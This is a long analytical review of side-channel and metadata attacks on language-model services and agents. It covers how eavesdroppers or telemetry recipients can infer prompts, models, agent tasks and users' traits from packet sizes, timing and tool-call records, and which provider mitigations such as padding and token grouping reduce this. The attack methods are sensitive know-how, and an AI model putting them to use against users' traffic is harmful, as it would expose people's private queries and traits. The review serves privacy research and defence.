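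*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that most providers now keep a separate cache for each account or organisation. It investigates whether OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, undoes this separation by sending different customers' requests under shared credentials. *KeyPooling* (2026) examines similar relays, but it mainly measures the number of cached input tokens that the provider reports, so it needs no timing data. An observer with access to a usage record can therefore see whether input was cached without having to infer it from the speed of the answer.

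### A claim to recover whole conversations

Most of these researchers inferred topics or recognised known prompts, but Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) claim in *NetEcho* to recover the text of both the prompt and the answer. They studied applications that handle structured medical and legal queries, and assumed an eavesdropper who could use the same application and collect thousands of similar conversations in advance. They then used language models to write text that resembled the closest of these conversations and fitted the victim's packets. They report recovering about 70% of the information in each conversation and succeeding in 95% of cases.

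A reconstruction counted as a success if it was at least 50% similar to the real prompt. In the medical test, much of that similarity came from the examples, which were the stored prompts that best matched the victim's traffic. These examples already scored 0.94 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the real prompt, because the medical prompts followed a template. The reconstructions scored between 0.94 and 0.96.

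The legal test is better evidence that packets can reveal an answer's wording. Reconstruction raised character similarity from 0.42 to 0.90 for DeepSeek's chatbot, but only to 0.49 for GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. The results for legal prompts were weaker. Similarity in meaning rose from 0.47 to between 0.54 and 0.58, and the examples from Weiss and colleagues show how different two sentences with such a score can be.

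Recognising topics worked much better. A classifier choosing among 100 legal topics, some far more common than others, was right 92% of the time for a chatbot that streamed single tokens and 80% of the time for the API. Ordinary chats can be about anything, so an eavesdropper would have no such list of topics and few similar examples to work from.

### Identifying the model and the type of request

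Pouryousef and colleagues recorded 60,000 single-user interactions by sending each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten models. The prompts fell into six categories: summaries, code, mathematics, logic, technical explanations and adversarial requests. The researchers downloaded the models and ran them on their own server, so the results do not show how well commercial providers' fixes work.

The classifier identified the model 97.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The best clue was the pattern of bursts, which are unbroken runs of packets in one direction. In a separate analysis, the number of bytes in each burst of the response identified the model 87% of the time, compared with 23% for the response's total volume. The classifier could also distinguish two models that shared an underlying network, one of which had received further training in scientific reasoning.

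The researchers trained a classifier for each model to identify the category of a prompt, and tested it on prompts it had not seen. The encrypted requests alone gave 51.7% accuracy, largely because prompts in some categories were much longer than in others. The researchers therefore used only the response traffic, which gave 67.4% accuracy, against 16.7% for guessing. The paper's abstract gives 76.7%, which does not match its detailed results. The classifiers most often confused code with mathematics, probably because both lead to answers with many steps.

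Pouryousef and colleagues also tested model identification after changing the conditions used in training. Adding instructions around each prompt without changing the task reduced identification from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing the temperature reduced it to 75.0%, 88.8% or 80.0%, depending on the setting. These tests do not show how well rewording would hide the type of request.

Temperature seems to matter less for identifying broad topics. McDonald and Bar Or found no significant effect when they varied it for one model, but it made a large difference when Wei and colleagues tried to identify exact questions. Randomness may change an answer's wording considerably while leaving its length and structure much the same.

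### What providers changed and what still leaks

The two main ways for providers to reduce these leaks are to pad each message by a random amount, which uses more data, and to group tokens, which makes the answer appear less smoothly. McDonald and Bar Or also tried adding fake packets. The table shows how much information remained. Its first three rows give the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting the money-laundering question, and the last two give the accuracy of identifying one of 50 medical questions.

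| Protection | Tested by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding, as Microsoft deployed it | McDonald and Bar Or | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Five tokens per message, simulated | McDonald and Bar Or | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Fake packets, simulated | McDonald and Bar Or | 98.1% | 93.3% |
| Random padding of up to 48 bytes, most exposed method | Wei and colleagues | 100% | 27% |
| Tokens from 20 steps per message, three methods | Wei and colleagues | 49–100% | 9–52% |

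The first three rows concern GPT-4o mini, for which these protections worked unusually poorly. For most of the other models McDonald and Bar Or tested, grouping tokens in fives removed most of the risk.

McDonald and Bar Or concluded that Microsoft's padding had probably ended the practical risk from current techniques, even though the score fell only from 97.5% to 92.9%. Base rates help to explain why. In their main experiment, the same model scored 93.4% without padding. With 10,000 other conversations for every target conversation, its projected precision was only 2.3% when it found a tenth of the targets. Precision was 100% when it found a twentieth, but that figure also comes from a test with few chances for a false alarm.

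How well padding works also depends on what other signals remain. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found in a simulation that padding left an observer with little more than the number of tokens in each group. Using only those counts, the observer could pick out the user's topic from ten medical topics 73% of the time for DeepSeek's chatbot, but only 11% of the time for GPT-4o's API, barely better than guessing.

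The same researchers point out that a provider's padding may not protect the end user. A company can build a chatbot on a padded API, receive the padded messages on its server, and then stream the text to its customers one token at a time without padding. An eavesdropper on a customer's Wi-Fi would see the unpadded stream.

McDonald and Bar Or began to notify providers in June 2025. Some declined to make changes and several never replied, but the paper does not name them. The latest status in the published accounts, which date from October and November 2025, is as follows:

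| Provider | Reported protection |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | random padding in streamed answers since August 2025; its chatbot groups and pads tokens |
| xAI | a fix since August 2025, method not described |
| Mistral | random padding since September 2025 |
| Microsoft Azure | random padding since October 2025 |
| Cloudflare | random padding since March 2024 |
| Anthropic and Google | their chatbots group and pad tokens; their APIs only group them |
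| DeepSeek | its API groups one to three tokens; its chatbot has no protection |
| Alibaba | groups about four tokens, no further fix reported |
| Amazon | no fix reported |

Accounts of OpenAI's API differ. Zhang, Wu and colleagues say it only groups tokens, perhaps because they collected their traffic before the change. Any of these providers may have changed its protection since then.

### What reaches a safety service instead

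Claude Code's standard telemetry gives a safety service the duration and token counts of each model call, but not the sizes of the chunks in which the answer arrives or the gaps between them. Pouryousef and colleagues' results suggest that much of the information about the prompt is lost without these details. The volume of a response alone identified the prompt's category 37% of the time, compared with 67.4% for all the response traffic. However, that volume was measured in network bytes, which are not the same as token counts. The service would gain little from identifying the model by its traffic, since its records normally include the model's name.

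Totals can reveal more when only a few answers are likely. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work by Tianchen Zhang, Gururaj Saileshwar and David Lie, who showed that the number of output tokens can indicate the target language of a translation or the category a model has assigned to its input. An eavesdropper has to estimate that number from the total response time, whereas a safety service may receive it exactly. Randomly padding the network messages does not change the count in the record. If the record also lists cached input tokens, it may show that a prompt began with the same text as an earlier one.

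Some services could receive much more than totals. A gateway that decrypts a stream might log an event for each piece of the answer and forward the events without the text. Suppose a medical assistant answers, "The patient should stop taking warfarin", and each word, with the space before it, is one token. A record of totals would show six tokens and a duration of perhaps a fifth of a second. The events would also show when each token was sent and how long it was, in this case 3, 8, 7, 5, 7 and 9 characters.

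That is the same kind of sequence Weiss and colleagues used, without the encryption overhead or padding that an eavesdropper faces. The service might also know the account, the model and exactly where each conversation began. Sending the events in batches would not hide the sequence if each event kept its own timestamp. The totals would be enough for a service that only needs to notice when a model call stalls or runs up a large bill.

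## Recovering an agent's task from order, size and timing

An agent may make dozens of model and tool calls before it answers, while a chatbot streams a single answer. A safety service that receives only totals for each call still gets the call's size, duration and place in the sequence, so losing packet timing matters less for agents than for chat.

### Why an agent run has more structure than a chat

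*Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) used metadata to compare several Microsoft 365 products in real use. The records contained no prompts or answers. Each user request to a research agent led to 9.4 model calls on average, compared with 2.5 for a workplace chat product. The research agent made 89% of its model calls without new input from the user. The median amount of text sent with each call grew from about 10,000 tokens to 68,000 by the 30th call.

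Runs differ greatly. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A request led to 10.8 tool calls on average, but half of requests needed two or fewer, and a tenth needed 30 or more. Tool calls lasted from milliseconds to hours, and the 4% that took longer than a minute accounted for 85% of the time spent on tools.

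The steps also tend to follow an order. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in benchmark tests mostly read and explored at first, and later ran commands and wrote files. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found much the same order in the sessions of open-source developers. An order that most coding jobs share can reveal that an agent is coding, but not whether it is fixing a bug or adding a feature. To tell those apart, an observer would need differences between runs, such as how long the reading lasts or how much text the tests return.

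Other kinds of work produce different traffic patterns, even when the traffic is encrypted. Zhang and colleagues give examples from agents built on ChatGPT. A web search produces one burst of traffic for the retrieval and another for the summary. An image request produces some text, a wait and then a large burst, while a plain text answer flows fairly evenly. *AI-Native 6G for Distributed Intelligence* reports similar contrasts. In its 2026 measurements, a shopping agent's peak traffic was nearly twice its average, and traffic from web-search agents was even more uneven.

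### Product, task class and step

An observer might try to identify the agent product, the kind of job it is doing or the step it is taking, and these can require quite different evidence. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compares six web agents by the timing of the requests that reach a website. ChatGPT's agent sent short bursts separated by long pauses, and 7 of its 30 trials took about 700 seconds, much longer than the rest. Such patterns can help a website's owner identify the visiting agent, but not its task.

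The more specialised the product, the more it reveals about the task. Someone who opens an agent that only draws diagrams presumably wants a diagram, but a coding agent has many uses. When Baumann and colleagues sorted developers' prompts by purpose, the most common specific purpose was understanding existing code, at 18%. Managing versions of the code, writing new code and debugging each made up 12–13%.

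A safety service usually knows the product and often receives each tool's name. But in Zhu and colleagues' data, three tools made up more than 80% of each coding agent's calls. For Claude Code, they were Bash, Read and Edit, and a Bash call can run almost any program. The task class is therefore the main thing left to infer. Researchers have only recently begun to label the different levels of agent activity separately. *ANT* (2026), a traffic dataset, has labels for risk, task scenario and individual step.

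### Recognising specialised agents

Zhang and colleagues built AgentPrint to identify agents and their activities from encrypted traffic. They chose 50 of the most popular GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users customise and publish, leaving out near-duplicates and GPTs that only chat. To get realistic requests, they asked each agent what it could do and had it suggest prompts, then refined these by hand. An automated browser submitted the prompts while the researchers recorded the traffic, giving 7,311 traces. They trained a neural network on the number of packets and bytes sent in each direction over time.

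The scores below are macro F1 scores for naming the agent. Guessing among 50 agents would score about 0.02.

| Test | Traffic with the ChatGPT service only | All traffic during the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 50 known agents | 0.824 | 0.866 |
| Unfamiliar agents included | 0.812 | 0.848 |

The right-hand column includes content that the browser loaded from other websites during the conversation. If an answer contained a link, the automated user followed it half the time. Part of the advantage therefore comes from loading the linked sites, which the agent's own telemetry might not record.

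The researchers made the test harder by giving identical prompts to agents with similar functions and mostly keeping to a single exchange. But they also made it easier by writing prompts to trigger each agent's special functions and discarding text-only answers of fewer than 500 characters. If somebody asks an email-writing agent a casual question about their health, it may answer as ChatGPT would, and its traffic would then look like an ordinary chat. The classifier did worst on general-purpose agents that mainly return text.

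For the test with unfamiliar agents, Zhang and colleagues collected only 428 traces from 166 GPTs outside the 50 they had chosen. Those 50 had about 48 million conversations by August 2024, while all GPTs together had more than 172 million by that October. This suggests that roughly seven in ten conversations were with agents outside the 50, so an eavesdropper would have many more chances than in the test to mistake an unfamiliar agent for a known one.

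AgentPrint also sorted conversations into five activities: calling an outside service, analysing a document, generating an image, sending the user to a link, and answering in plain text. The macro F1 score is 0.924 in the paper's main text and 0.889 in its appendix. Zhang and colleagues excluded web browsing because it often occurred alongside the other activities. Each label covers a whole conversation, so the result does not show that an observer could pick out every step of a long run. The researchers also used the identified agents to infer people's occupations.

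### Recognising what a team of agents is doing

Identifying a specialised GPT almost identifies its task. Pouryousef and colleagues avoided this by running every task on the same model, Llama 3.2 3B, with teams of two to five agents. The ten task classes were bargaining, research, coding, database work, bug fixing, resolving software issues, report writing, clinical reasoning, contract analysis and debate. Each class had 15 tasks, which the teams repeated up to 15 times. In some teams every agent could message every other, and in others a central planner coordinated the work. The observer could see the encrypted traffic between the agents and the model, but not the messages between agents.

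The table gives the balanced accuracy of the classifiers. Guessing would score 10%.

| What the classifier used | Every agent connected | Central planner |
|---|---|---|
| All features of all agents' traffic | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| No sizes, only features such as timing, pauses and direction | 54.0% | 58.7% |
| Traffic of one agent | 66.5% | 78.0% |
| Traffic of up to four agents | 84.3% | 85.9% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher accuracy, up to 90.7%, which does not appear in the detailed results. The number of runs also differs, from 2,838 in the abstract to 3,970 in the methods section, so the two accuracy figures may come from different versions of the dataset.

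Sizes clearly helped, and the most useful single feature was the amount of data in the bursts that agents sent to the model, which contain the task description. Pouryousef and colleagues took six of the ten classes from separate collections of problems, including medical exam questions, legal texts and debate motions. A contract is much longer than a debate motion, so the classifier may have partly learned the typical length of problems in each collection. That would help less with a real company's contracts and bug reports. They excluded request traffic from their experiment with single prompts for this reason.

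The scores without sizes are still more than five times chance, and they are more convincing evidence than the scores with sizes that agents work differently on different tasks. They also imply that padding every message to the same size would still leave a good deal to observe.

The results for one agent matter to a service that monitors only part of a team, such as a restaurant's agent but not its suppliers'. In this experiment, one agent's traffic was usually enough to identify the whole team's task. The task was easier to identify this way for the planner's teams, perhaps because the planner divides the work in a more regular pattern.

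But a classifier's accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the researchers trained it on fully connected teams and tested it on teams with a planner, or vice versa, even though the tasks and the model stayed the same. A company that reorganises its agents could therefore unintentionally make an observer's training data much less useful.

Claude Code's telemetry includes counterparts to many of these features, such as the token counts of each model call. Nobody in these studies trained a classifier on such records, but the experiment suggests that hiding the packets alone would not hide the task.

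### Recognising a workflow that has run before

Dangol tested a different arrangement, in which independent agents work together over A2A. Dangol combined the protocol's official sample agents into nine classes of workflow. The 270 runs used live models from OpenAI and Google. A classifier that used only what a network observer could record identified the class 67% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

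Very little of this came from the token stream. A typical run contained 376 messages, mostly small pieces of streamed output. When Dangol merged the pieces of each step into one observation, about 11 remained per run, and accuracy fell only from 68% to 67%. A telemetry record with one entry per step might therefore be about as informative as the full traffic.

To see which signals mattered, Dangol used simulated workflows with message sizes and timings measured from real A2A software. There were six classes, so guessing would be right 17% of the time:

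| Signal available to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Identifiers of the agents | 100% |
| Time between messages | 84% |
| Volume of data | 68% |
| Order and number of messages | 45% |

Removing any one signal from the full set lowered accuracy by at most six percentage points, because the remaining signals carried much of the same information. These workflows were more orderly than real ones. In the 270 real runs, identifiers revealed little because all the agents worked behind one coordinating program.

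The classifier did not always need the whole run. In the real runs, it was right 37% of the time after the first three-tenths and reached its full accuracy of 67% by four-tenths. With slightly different features, the paper reports 37% after only one-tenth. Someone watching live would not know how much of the run had passed, so these figures do not translate directly into minutes of warning. Dangol also tested what an observer could gain by acting before a workflow ends.

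The most important test used workflows the classifier had not seen in training. Each of the nine classes had three versions, each using a different combination of agents. Suppose one class is paying a supplier. One version might check a contract before paying, another might ask an accounts agent for approval, and a third might convert the currency. A classifier that had learned the general pattern of paying a supplier should recognise the third version after training on the other two.

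When Dangol left one version of each class out of training and tested on it, accuracy fell to 18%, and the classifier was never right for seven of the nine classes. If the classes were equally large, it was right about four times in five on the other two. The versions of those two classes may have had something in common, or the classifier may have chosen those two labels very often. In the original test, it had identified the exact version, out of 27, as often as it identified the class. Dangol concludes that the classifier recognises specific recurring workflows and does not infer the purpose of a new one.

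The 67% should therefore be read as evidence that an observer who already knows a company's routine jobs may recognise them when they run again. That observer would learn little about a job that the company's agents put together for the first time.

Pouryousef and colleagues' results are somewhat more encouraging for an observer. They tested only on tasks absent from the training data, and the classifier could still name the class. But the new tasks came from the same collections of problems and ran on the same kind of team, so they probably resembled the training tasks more closely than Dangol's unfamiliar versions did. The fall to 52% between team structures is consistent with Dangol's result, though much milder.

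### Are agents unusually revealing?

Zhang and colleagues argue that agents' tools and workflows make their traffic more distinctive than that of chatbots. Dangol instead compared agents with microservices, small programs that each do one job, such as checking a password, and call one another over a network. Large websites often consist of hundreds of them. Dangol took records of such calls from a public dataset of a working computer cluster and classed each chain of calls by the service that started it. The agent and microservice datasets each had nine classes and 270 traces, and the classifier used the same features for both.

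| Part of the run observed | Agents | Microservices |
|---|---|---|
| First tenth | 37% | 87% |
| Whole run | 66% | 92% |

The microservices were easier to classify than the agents, particularly at the start. This is strong evidence against the idea that agents are more revealing than structured software in general. Whether agents are less revealing is less clear, because the classes are not quite equivalent. The service that starts a chain is fixed code and largely determines what follows, whereas a class of agent workflow covered three combinations of agents, with a language model producing different text each time. Agents might look more like microservices if every class had only one version.

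Dangol argues for treating agents differently from microservices partly because different parties can observe their traffic. The company that runs a website usually owns the network between its microservices, so the party that can most easily analyse the traffic already knows what the software does. Agents that use A2A may belong to companies that do not trust one another, and their messages cross networks, relays and registries run by others, who can learn something they could not otherwise know.

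Agents can also act on their results without waiting for a person, so an early guess at an agent's task could be worth money, even if it is often wrong. For example, an observer could profit from learning that a rival's agent is about to bid for something, but could do little with the knowledge that a website is calculating postage. This applies less to agents that must ask a person before they pay or sign.

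A safety service is outside the company, but the company chose to send it the records, so it does not fit neatly into either situation. Recognising a job early could help the service stop a harmful run, but could also let it learn about a customer's bid.

### What the experiments leave unproved

In each of these tests the categories were about equally common, which flatters the results. Take Pouryousef and colleagues' accuracy of 85.3% for fully connected teams. With ten equally common classes, the remaining 14.7% of answers are false alarms for one class or another. Averaged over the ten classes, that is a false-positive rate of about 1.6%:

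$$f = \frac{0.147 / 10}{0.9} \approx 0.016$$

Suppose a service used the classifier to find contract analysis, and it performed at this average level. If contract analysis made up one run in 10, 85% of the classifier's alarms would be correct. That share would fall to about 35% at one run in 100, and to 5% at one in 1,000. Even these figures assume that every other run belongs to one of the nine remaining classes.

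Real work often does not fit the classes. Baumann and colleagues could not assign a specific purpose to 31.5% of the prompts in their data and put them under "other". In 48% of Claude Code sessions, the agent handed at least one job to a subagent, a second agent that it starts itself. Users interrupted 4.5% of the agents' turns. In one session, a developer may ask for an explanation, then a fix, then a change to the fix. Such a session has no single task for an observer to recover, although telemetry that marks each prompt would let a service separate the requests.

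Benchmarks leave out much of what happens in real sessions. Zhu and colleagues note that benchmarks typically pose one narrow problem at a time, and that some restrict the agent to a single tool. Real sessions also include pauses by the people involved. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examines a day of records from three deployed agents and reports that sessions spend much more time idle than working, and that the programs around the agents make extra model calls. A classifier trained on clean benchmark runs would have had no examples of these pauses and extra calls.

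The choice of model could matter just as much. Yuan and colleagues ran Claude Code with openly available models on a set of data-analysis tasks. Google's Gemma averaged 18 turns per task with its reasoning mode on and 109 with it off, including one run of 786. The runs with reasoning off were longer mainly because 95% of the model's attempts to edit files failed and it kept retrying. Their length reflects the model's difficulties more than the task.

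The agent teams in Pouryousef and colleagues' study all used the same model, which had only about three billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind leading commercial agents. Such a small model may loop or give up where a stronger one would finish, which could make tasks either easier or harder to tell apart. Holding the model constant was a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the task, but it leaves open whether a classifier would still work with a different model. That question matters in practice because models can change often. The developers in Zhu and colleagues' study used 23 in roughly eight months.

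According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a network observer also needs a place to capture the traffic and needs models trained for each agent and provider. The result is only a probability, and it does not show which program or user was responsible. A safety service avoids several of these problems because its records contain identifiers.

Tasks could be easier to recover in ordinary deployments than in laboratory ones. A company may run the same invoice check every night with the same tools and model, and Dangol's classifier exploited that kind of repetition. But the researchers knew the purpose of every training run. A service that receives only metadata could detect that a pattern recurs at two o'clock each night, and when it changes. To identify the pattern as an invoice check, the service would need a revealing tool name, a similar run with a known purpose, or an explanation from the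 customer.

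## Inferring who the user is

An observer who has worked out what an agent is doing may also learn something about the person using it. They may recognise that two runs belong to the same person without knowing who that is, infer a trait such as the user's religion or health, or find out the user's name. Success at one of these is only weak evidence that the observer can do the others. A shop assistant, for example, can recognise a regular customer without knowing their name, and can guess that a stranger with a pushchair has a child.

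### What an account identifier already settles

A safety service can often recognise or name a user without inference. Claude Code sends the email address of signed-in users, which is usually enough for both. A service that receives only session and installation identifiers can recognise the installation but can't name its user, and two people who share a laptop would look like one user. If the account fields identify an application's credential, the service may not be able to tell the application's users apart.

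None of these fields contains a trait, but a work email address includes the employer's domain, and anyone with a person's name can look them up elsewhere. Research on inference therefore matters most for traits and for records with the identifiers removed.

### Guessing traits from tool calls

*How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a language model can infer about a user from an agent's tool calls. Its benchmark, PrivacyTrace, contains 1,000 synthetic users aged 18 to 80 from 26 countries, sampled to match population statistics. Each user has 17 attributes. Thirteen are traits or circumstances: age, sex, ethnicity, citizenship, current location, birthplace, education, income, relationship status, religion, occupation, physical condition and mental condition. The other four are a name, an email address, a phone number and a government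 identifier.

A language model wrote one task for each user in each of four domains: travel, health, shopping and career learning. It had instructions to leave out identifiers and unrelated sensitive information. A model then played the user in conversation with an agent, which used real tools from 25 MCP servers. The 4,000 runs contained 67,950 tool calls, or about 17 per run.

The observer, also a language model, received the tool calls but not the conversation. It had to give an answer for all 17 attributes, even without evidence. For comparison, the same model guessed from the attributes' definitions alone.

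| What the observer received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Definitions of the attributes only | 17.97% |
| One server's part of a run | 24.24% |
| All tool calls in one run | 26.25% |
| All tool calls in four linked runs, one per domain | 32.77% |

On average, the observer got about three of the 17 attributes right by guessing, four and a half from one run, and five and a half from four runs. Three other language models did about as well from single runs, scoring between 25.29% and 28.32%.

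Only 35 of the observer's 16,000 answers for identifiers were correct, 34 of them names and one a phone number. Including identifiers therefore lowers its overall score. On the other 13 attributes, the observer was right about 34% of the time. Guessing would be right about 23.5% of the time on those attributes, if it also got almost no identifiers right.

The observer was right most often about the user's citizenship (58%), religion (50%) and ethnicity (50%). It identified the user's current city and country 38% of the time. These attributes are related, and a further experiment suggests that the observer used such relationships. Duan and colleagues first asked it to select the attributes for which it saw evidence in the tool calls. It selected 17% of the attributes and was right about 46% of those. They then gave a model these answers without the tool calls and asked it to fill in the rest.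 The model was right 21.8% of the time, compared with 18.5% for guessing the same attributes.

Part of the success comes from knowing which traits tend to go together. The researchers had matched users' religion and ethnicity to each country's statistics, so an observer who worked out that a user lived in Poland would usually be right to guess that they were Christian, but would be wrong if the user was one of the country's Buddhists.

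Shopping tasks revealed the most, with 31.9% of attributes inferred correctly, followed by travel with 28.3%. The rates were lower for health (23.3%) and career learning (21.6%). Shopping and travel queries contain more places, products and budgets, which help in inferring many attributes, though a health query may disclose something very sensitive. The most revealing servers included those for geocoding (turning place names into coordinates), flight search, web search, weather and time.

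### Metadata alone did worse than guessing

Duan and colleagues ran a test with parts of the record removed, which produced the result closest to a safety service's situation. Guessing gives 17.97%, which is the baseline for all four rows.

| Parts of the record | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Metadata and call order only | 14.53% |
| With results added | 24.54% |
| With arguments added | 27.71% |
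| With both added | 26.25% |

Arguments alone were more useful than arguments and results together. A hotel search may include the user's destination and budget, while the results list many hotels they will never visit, and this extra text can distract a model.

With metadata alone, the model scored 14.53%, which is worse than guessing. An observer can always ignore the metadata and guess, so the model must have used it badly, perhaps by giving too much weight to the tool names. A classifier trained on labelled examples might have learned which names to ignore. The score is therefore evidence that a language model without such training gained nothing from this metadata, though the metadata may still have contained information about the users.

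The design of the test also limited what metadata could reveal. Every user did one task in each domain, and the agent had the same tools for everyone, so users could not be told apart by what they chose to do. Outside the test, a tool called `schedule_dialysis` might appear only in the records of kidney patients. The test covered one run at a time, and the records the researchers describe contain no times or sizes, both of which Claude Code sends by default.

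### Domains can reveal what tool names do not

*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict this, because it reports inferring both prompts and traits from metadata. The agents in the study run on a user's own computer and use the web to research questions, often visiting 70 to 140 domains per question. An internet provider can usually see these domains even though it can't read the pages.

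To recover prompts, the researchers gave a language model the list of domains from a run, along with five examples from other topics, and had it guess the user's prompt. Another model scored the guesses from 0 to 1. Across 20 test prompts, the guesses averaged 0.77 for having the same purpose as the real prompt, 0.74 for needing the same kind of source and 0.52 for being about the same thing. Part of the score takes little information to reach, since an observer who saw only 2% of the domains (one or two websites) still scored 0.35 for purpose and 0.41 for the kind of source.

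Adding visit times did not help consistently and slightly reduced the scores for purpose and source. Complete web addresses, which an internet provider normally can't see, raised both scores to about 0.81. These results agree with those of Duan and colleagues, since in both studies most of the information came from values with a meaning.

The apparent contradiction arises largely because a domain counts as metadata in network traffic but is part of a tool argument in telemetry. The list of domains is therefore closer to the arguments in PrivacyTrace than to its metadata. A safety service that receives neither arguments nor domains lacks the main evidence used in both studies.

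### A browsing style is not a trait

Timing and size can still distinguish users by how they behave. *PersonaFingerprint* (Song, Wang and Martin, 2026) used only the size, direction and spacing of packets to identify the right category out of 16 about 84% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

The categories were 15 invented browsing styles and a sixteenth for all other styles. One style was a price-sensitive shopper who compared many products, and another was an impatient skimmer who soon left each page. A language model acted out the 15 styles on ten websites, including Amazon, Reddit and LinkedIn, and another agent carried out its instructions in a real browser. Someone who reads every review plausibly produces different traffic from someone who flicks through the pictures, which would explain why packets can reveal the difference.

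The study may be better evidence about agents than about people. It shows that agents with different instructions can produce recognisably different traffic, but not that packets reveal who is browsing. One of the styles was called "Cautious Older Non-Expert User", but the language model was producing its own version of how such a person would act, so a classifier that recognises the style has not detected anyone's age.

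Song, Wang and Martin also tested classifiers on styles outside their categories. On average, the classifiers gave 34% of such traffic a confident but wrong label from the 15 known styles. The researchers argue that a near miss can still be useful for profiling, because an unfamiliar style may resemble a known one.

### What longer observation adds

An observer who follows the same user for longer can combine several weak clues. In PrivacyTrace, linking four runs raised the share of attributes inferred correctly from 26% to 33%. Jeong and colleagues tested a longer period by simulating a week of use in seven sessions. For each synthetic person, they chose five of 32 traits and had a language model write 21 to 35 prompts that revealed those traits openly or indirectly. An agent ran the prompts, and another model inferred the traits of 35 people from the domains the agent visited.

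After three sessions, the model had inferred 6 to 10 traits with a score above 0.7 for most people. After seven sessions, it had inferred 12 to 14 for most people and as many as 19 for some. The highest average scores were for health insurance (0.98), veteran status (0.90) and employment status (0.88). Religion scored between 0.73 and 0.77, and political views scored slightly lower.

These scores are hard to interpret because the study doesn't report what an observer would score by guessing. If most of the synthetic people had health insurance and few were veterans, as in the United States, an observer could score highly on both traits without any evidence. The scores also give partial credit, so an age estimate that is ten years off earns about 0.67. The five chosen traits typically scored above 0.7, and the others often scored above 0.5, though part of that is probably due to guessing.

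Zhang and colleagues, who identified specialised GPTs from encrypted traffic, investigated whether a person's choice of agents reveals their occupation. They showed 49 people 55 agents and asked each person to rank five they would probably use at work. To simulate identifying the agents from traffic, they added errors to the rankings at their classifier's error rate, then used the results to sort each person into one of 11 occupational groups. They did not record these people's traffic.

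The correct occupational group, out of 11, was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time. This is weak evidence, because 33 of the 49 people were managers, technologists, or clerks and service workers, and always naming those three groups would be right 67% of the time. The first guess is better evidence, since it was right 46% of the time, compared with 27% for always guessing "manager". The choice of agents seems to reveal something about occupation, and more for some jobs than others. The first guess was right 90% of the time for the six medical workers and never for the two operators.

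For synthetic users in occupations where language models are most useful, the right group was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time. Always guessing the three largest groups would have been right 52% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues included all 923 occupations in a US government database, the top-three accuracy fell to 58.9%.

In one study, a language model judged what using each of 12,432 popular GPTs would disclose about the user. It found that 80% revealed or hinted at the user's occupation, compared with 3.7% for health, 2.2% for religion and 0.9% for political orientation. The model worked only from the GPTs' names and descriptions, and nobody checked its judgements against real users. The results suggest that most agents disclose little about the most sensitive traits, while a few disclose a great deal. For example, someone who regularly consults an agent about the Quran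 has probably revealed their religion.

### Why the results are compatible

The four studies differ in what the observer could see, for how long, and what the observer tried to infer. The last column gives the score without the signal, where a comparison is possible.

| Researchers | Signal | Period | Target | Result | Without the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | tool metadata and order | one run | 17 attributes | 14.5% | 18.0% |
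| Duan and colleagues | the same, with arguments | one run | 17 attributes | 27.7% | 18.0% |
| Jeong and colleagues | domains visited | seven sessions | 32 traits | 12–14 traits above 0.7 for most people | not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | five preferred agents | usual work | occupational group, first guess | 46% | 27% |
| Song, Wang and Martin | packet sizes and gaps | 1,000 packets | 16 browsing styles | 84% | 6% |

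The percentages can't be ranked. Recognising invented styles 84% of the time is not stronger evidence of a privacy threat than inferring real people's occupations 46% of the time.

The difference between the first and fourth rows is particularly relevant to telemetry. In PrivacyTrace, tool names revealed nothing useful about users because they all did the same kinds of task with the same tools. In the study of occupations, agent names were the only evidence, and they were useful because people chose different agents. A safety service that keeps records for months could fall anywhere between these cases. If a company's developers all use Bash, Read and Edit, their tool names will reveal little about them as individuals. If its staff choose among hundreds of specialised tools, the names could reveal much more.

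None of the four studies tested trait inference from months of default telemetry, so the risk to users in that situation is only an estimate. The 14.53% result shouldn't be treated as an upper limit, and the results from domains shouldn't be applied to records without them.

### Joining records and finding a name

The tests with several sessions assumed that the observer already knew which records belonged to the same user. Duan and colleagues assumed a persistent user identity, and Jeong and colleagues suggest that an observer could use an internet address. If an organisation removes such identifiers, the observer first has to join the records by other means, which is called linkage.

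Earlier research suggests that removing names is often not enough to prevent identification. The best-known example is Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov's 2008 attack on Netflix film ratings. Jeong and colleagues cite it as evidence that a few traces of behaviour can often identify a person. They also describe a study by Oliveira and colleagues in which as few as four visited domains singled out most users in real browsing data. In another, by Crichton and colleagues, people's patterns of visited domains stayed recognisable for years, even after they cleared their cookies. Other researchers matched anonymised browsing logs to the same people's activity on other platforms.

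Sparse records can identify people because few individuals share the same combination of ordinary facts. Suppose a company replaces the names of its 4,000 employees with random codes, and each employee keeps the same code. A colleague knows four things about when Ruth used certain tools, and each of them is true of one employee in 20. If the four facts are independent, the expected number of other employees who match them all by chance is

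$$4{,}000 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{20}\right)^4 = 0.025$$

Ruth's code would almost certainly be the only match. By the earlier measure, each fact provides about 4.3 bits, and singling out one person among 4,000 takes about 12 bits. Real facts are rarely independent, because people in the same team use the same tools on the same days, so in practice, an observer would usually need more of them. A fact that is true of everybody, such as having used Bash, provides no bits.

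A stable code protects Ruth's name only until somebody connects it to her once. After that, everything else recorded under the code can be linked to her too. The code also lets the safety service recognise her from the start, which it may need to do to notice unusual activity on her account.

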